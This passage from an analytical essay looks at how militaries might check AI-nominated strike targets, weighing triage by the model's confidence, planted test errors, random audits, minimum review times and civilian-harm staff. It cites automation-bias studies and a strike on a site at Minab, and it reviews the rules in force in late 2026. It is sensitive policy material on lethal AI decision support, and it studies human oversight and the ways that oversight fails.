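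Judging first also takes time, since the reviewer has to read the evidence without the machine's summary. And it is hard to hide the machine's answer from reviewers whose queue contains only targets it nominated, so they would have to see some folders it rejected too.

### Sending only doubtful cases to people

A force with little time for review could save it for the cases where the machine is unsure. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) tested this on fact-checking. About 2,000 people each judged whether 40 statements written from Wikipedia were true. For some statements, they saw the language model GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that the statement was true, which the researchers had adjusted to match how often the model was right. In the versions with automation, software settled a statement by itself when the model was fairly confident. When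 people could see the probability, for example, the software settled every statement that the model rated below 33 percent or above 69 percent likely to be true.

| Who decides | Accuracy | Average human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People, without the AI | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People, who see the AI's probability | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| Software if confident, otherwise people who see the probability | 74.9% | 20 seconds |
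| Software if confident, otherwise people who do not see it | 74.7% | 16 seconds |

Sending only doubtful statements to people improved accuracy and cut the time by more than half. Showing them the probability on those statements added almost nothing. Even the best possible formula for combining each person's answer with the AI's would have reached only 75.3 percent accuracy. This is consistent with *Beyond AI advice*, because both studies found that people who see the AI's answer and then decide for themselves do worse than a system that combines their answer with the AI's.

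Other evidence supports hiding the machine's answer on hard cases. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence, 76 of which the AI got wrong. Showing people the AI's top two answers helped them a great deal on the questions it got right, but not meaningfully on those it got wrong. This pattern did not appear when people answered smaller parts of a question without seeing the AI's answers.

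Applying the method to targets is much harder. If software settled the confident cases, it would approve strikes without human review, which both Central Command and the Israeli military say they do not allow. A force could let software discard low-scoring people, as any threshold already does, and have a person check every remaining name, taking longer over doubtful cases. But that would still rely on the software's confidence scores, and the Air Force's experimental tool was only about 25 percent accurate when its confidence score was 90 percent. Agarwal and colleagues also counted every mistake equally, but killing a civilian is a very different error from missing a militant.

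The Minab site would probably have received only a quick check under a rule that reserved careful review for doubtful cases, because staff were highly confident that it was a military facility.

### Planted errors

Airports keep screeners alert when real weapons are rare by using software that inserts a stored image of a gun or bomb into the X-ray of an ordinary bag, records whether the screener reacts, and then reveals that it was a test. A targeting command could mix false nominations into its reviewers' queue in the same way. This would raise the share of errors reviewers see, which matters because Wolfe's observers missed far more of the items they were searching for when those items were rare. It would also give officers feedback, which they seldom get from real strikes.

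The method could also estimate how many real errors remain. Suppose a command adds 100 planted errors to 1,000 real nominations. Reviewers catch 70 of the planted errors and correctly reject 56 of the real nominations. If they catch real errors at the same 70% rate, the list started with about 80 and still contains about 24. Because the rate is based on only 100 planted errors, the number remaining is probably between 16 and 37.

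This adds about 10 percent to review time, and someone has to write convincing folders. The main objection is safety. A fake target must never reach an aircrew, so the command would have to remove every one before the list left the review cell. The estimate would also be wrong if the planted errors were easier to spot than real ones. A folder whose text contradicts its photograph tests whether a reviewer is reading, but the Minab folder may have contained no contradiction. Old folders on buildings that have since changed use would be a better test. There seems to be no public trial of planted errors in a targeting cell.

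### Random audits

An audit reinvestigates a random sample of approved targets, preferably before the strike and with new evidence. In the example with 960 approved targets, 10 of them wrong, an audit of 50 has only a 41 percent chance of including any errors, while an audit of 300 has a 98 percent chance. At half an hour per target, auditing 50 takes 25 hours and auditing 300 takes 150.

Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, propose audits for a similar problem, the flood of security alerts on a submarine's computer network. Their system would hide more low-value alerts when the crew is busy, keep every hidden alert for later inspection, and regularly force the operator to review a sample. They concede that hiding alerts could train operators to approve whatever is left, and the forced reviews are partly meant to counter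 this. They have not tested the design, and they call their central claim about workload a hypothesis.

Audits can also do harm if commanders misuse the result. The Israeli army reportedly took a good result for a sample of Lavender's selections as a reason to stop checking the rest. An audit is safer if its result can lead to more review but not less.

Hudson (2026), in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, calls for a stronger response to grave civilian harm, with a mandatory pause, an independent audit and a public account. He writes that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran, so a pause could stop a large part of a campaign. Commanders would probably accept a pause only if it covered a narrow class of targets, such as buildings whose records were several years old.

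### Minimum times and daily caps

A minimum review time and a cap on approvals are two forms of the same limit. Twenty reviewers who work ten hours a day and must spend 30 minutes on each target can approve at most 400 targets a day. To have 1,000 targets approved by the end of the first day of a war, the command would need 50 reviewers or would have to start the original 20 a day and a half earlier.

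That is often possible for buildings, which do not move and may have been on file for years. The New Indian Express reports that the collapse of negotiations shortly before the war with Iran compressed the work on more than 1,000 targets into days. A command could prepare for this by reviewing its lists regularly in peacetime. But commanders could fairly object that a 30-minute rule would let a rocket launcher that is about to drive away fire first. Exempting urgent targets solves this but gives staff a reason to call more targets urgent.

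The evidence for a minimum review time is indirect. The pathologists in Rosbach's experiment relied more on the AI and made larger mistakes under a time limit, but that does not show how much time is enough. A reviewer can also meet a minimum by opening a folder and waiting, without reading it. The deadlines in American vetting set a maximum time but no minimum.

Smaller delays may help as well. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) cites studies in which an extra click or a disclaimer at an important moment reduced people's reliance on AI. The extra step should come before a reviewer approves the machine's output, because requiring it before a rejection, as the Home Office's immigration tool does, makes agreeing easier than disagreeing.

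### Training and civilian-harm staff

Kahn and colleagues favour training, partly because West Point cadets followed wrong advice less often than comparable civilians. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 experiments with 19,774 participants, also found that professional expertise and knowledge of AI affect automation bias. Explanations of the machine's output were often not enough, and could strengthen misplaced trust among less experienced users. Making people put more effort into verifying was more promising.

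Expertise doesn't fully protect reviewers from an AI's mistakes either. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and paid online workers made teaching decisions with an AI's suggestions. When the AI's label was wrong, the tutors were wrong 66 percent of the time and the online workers 76 percent. People who saw no suggestion did significantly better on those questions.

Good reviewers also take years to train, so a command cannot wait until a war starts to train them. Shanahan, who once ran Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had become a dying career field over two decades of counterterrorism. As early as 2017, he could barely find people for such jobs.

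Separate civilian-harm staff are more likely to provide an independent check on a target because they ask who lives, works and studies around a building, while intelligence analysts ask whether the building is what the file says. There is little evidence that these teams prevent deaths, since nobody has compared similar commands with and without them. Cost is a weak objection to having these teams, because Central Command's was small even before Hegseth's cuts.

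Hegseth's objection is about the conduct of war. In September 2025 he told senior officers that he wanted to "untie the hands" of troops and dismissed restrictive rules of engagement as stupid. Former staff strongly disagree. Wes Bryant, who worked on civilian-harm assessments at the Pentagon, told ProPublica that the United States was abandoning norms it had tried to establish since the Second World War, with "zero accountability".

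### What the rules require in late 2026

The law of war imposes a duty to verify targets but sets no minimum time or number of checks. Human Rights Watch argues in *Iran* (2026) that the use of outdated intelligence at Minab shows a failure to take all feasible precautions.

American military policy is less specific than its long sequence of reviews suggests. The Pentagon has twice revised its 2018 doctrine without publishing the text, but press accounts from the summer of 2026 still describe interagency vetting and civilian-harm reviews as optional. Directive 3000.09 requires that people can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it applies to weapons, not to software that proposes targets.

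Intelligence Community Directive 203 also requires analysts at American intelligence agencies to describe how reliable their sources are, state their uncertainty and consider alternative explanations. An analyst who wrote a report on the Minab site under these rules should have mentioned that the imagery was seven years old. But the directive applies to written analysis, and a database entry that staff load into Maven may carry no such warning.

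European rules on police and border systems are stricter. The EU Court's ruling on passenger data requires objective criteria for review, written records and enough staff. The EU's AI Act excludes military and national security uses, but for high-risk systems it requires that human overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias. Romeo and Conti cite legal scholars who think that neither the act nor the EU's data protection law adequately addresses that bias when people and machines decide together.

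None of these rules sets a minimum review time, caps daily approvals or requires a force to measure how many errors its reviewers catch. An American officer could therefore approve 80 targets an hour without breaking any published numerical limit, though a court might still find that the command had not done everything feasible to verify them.
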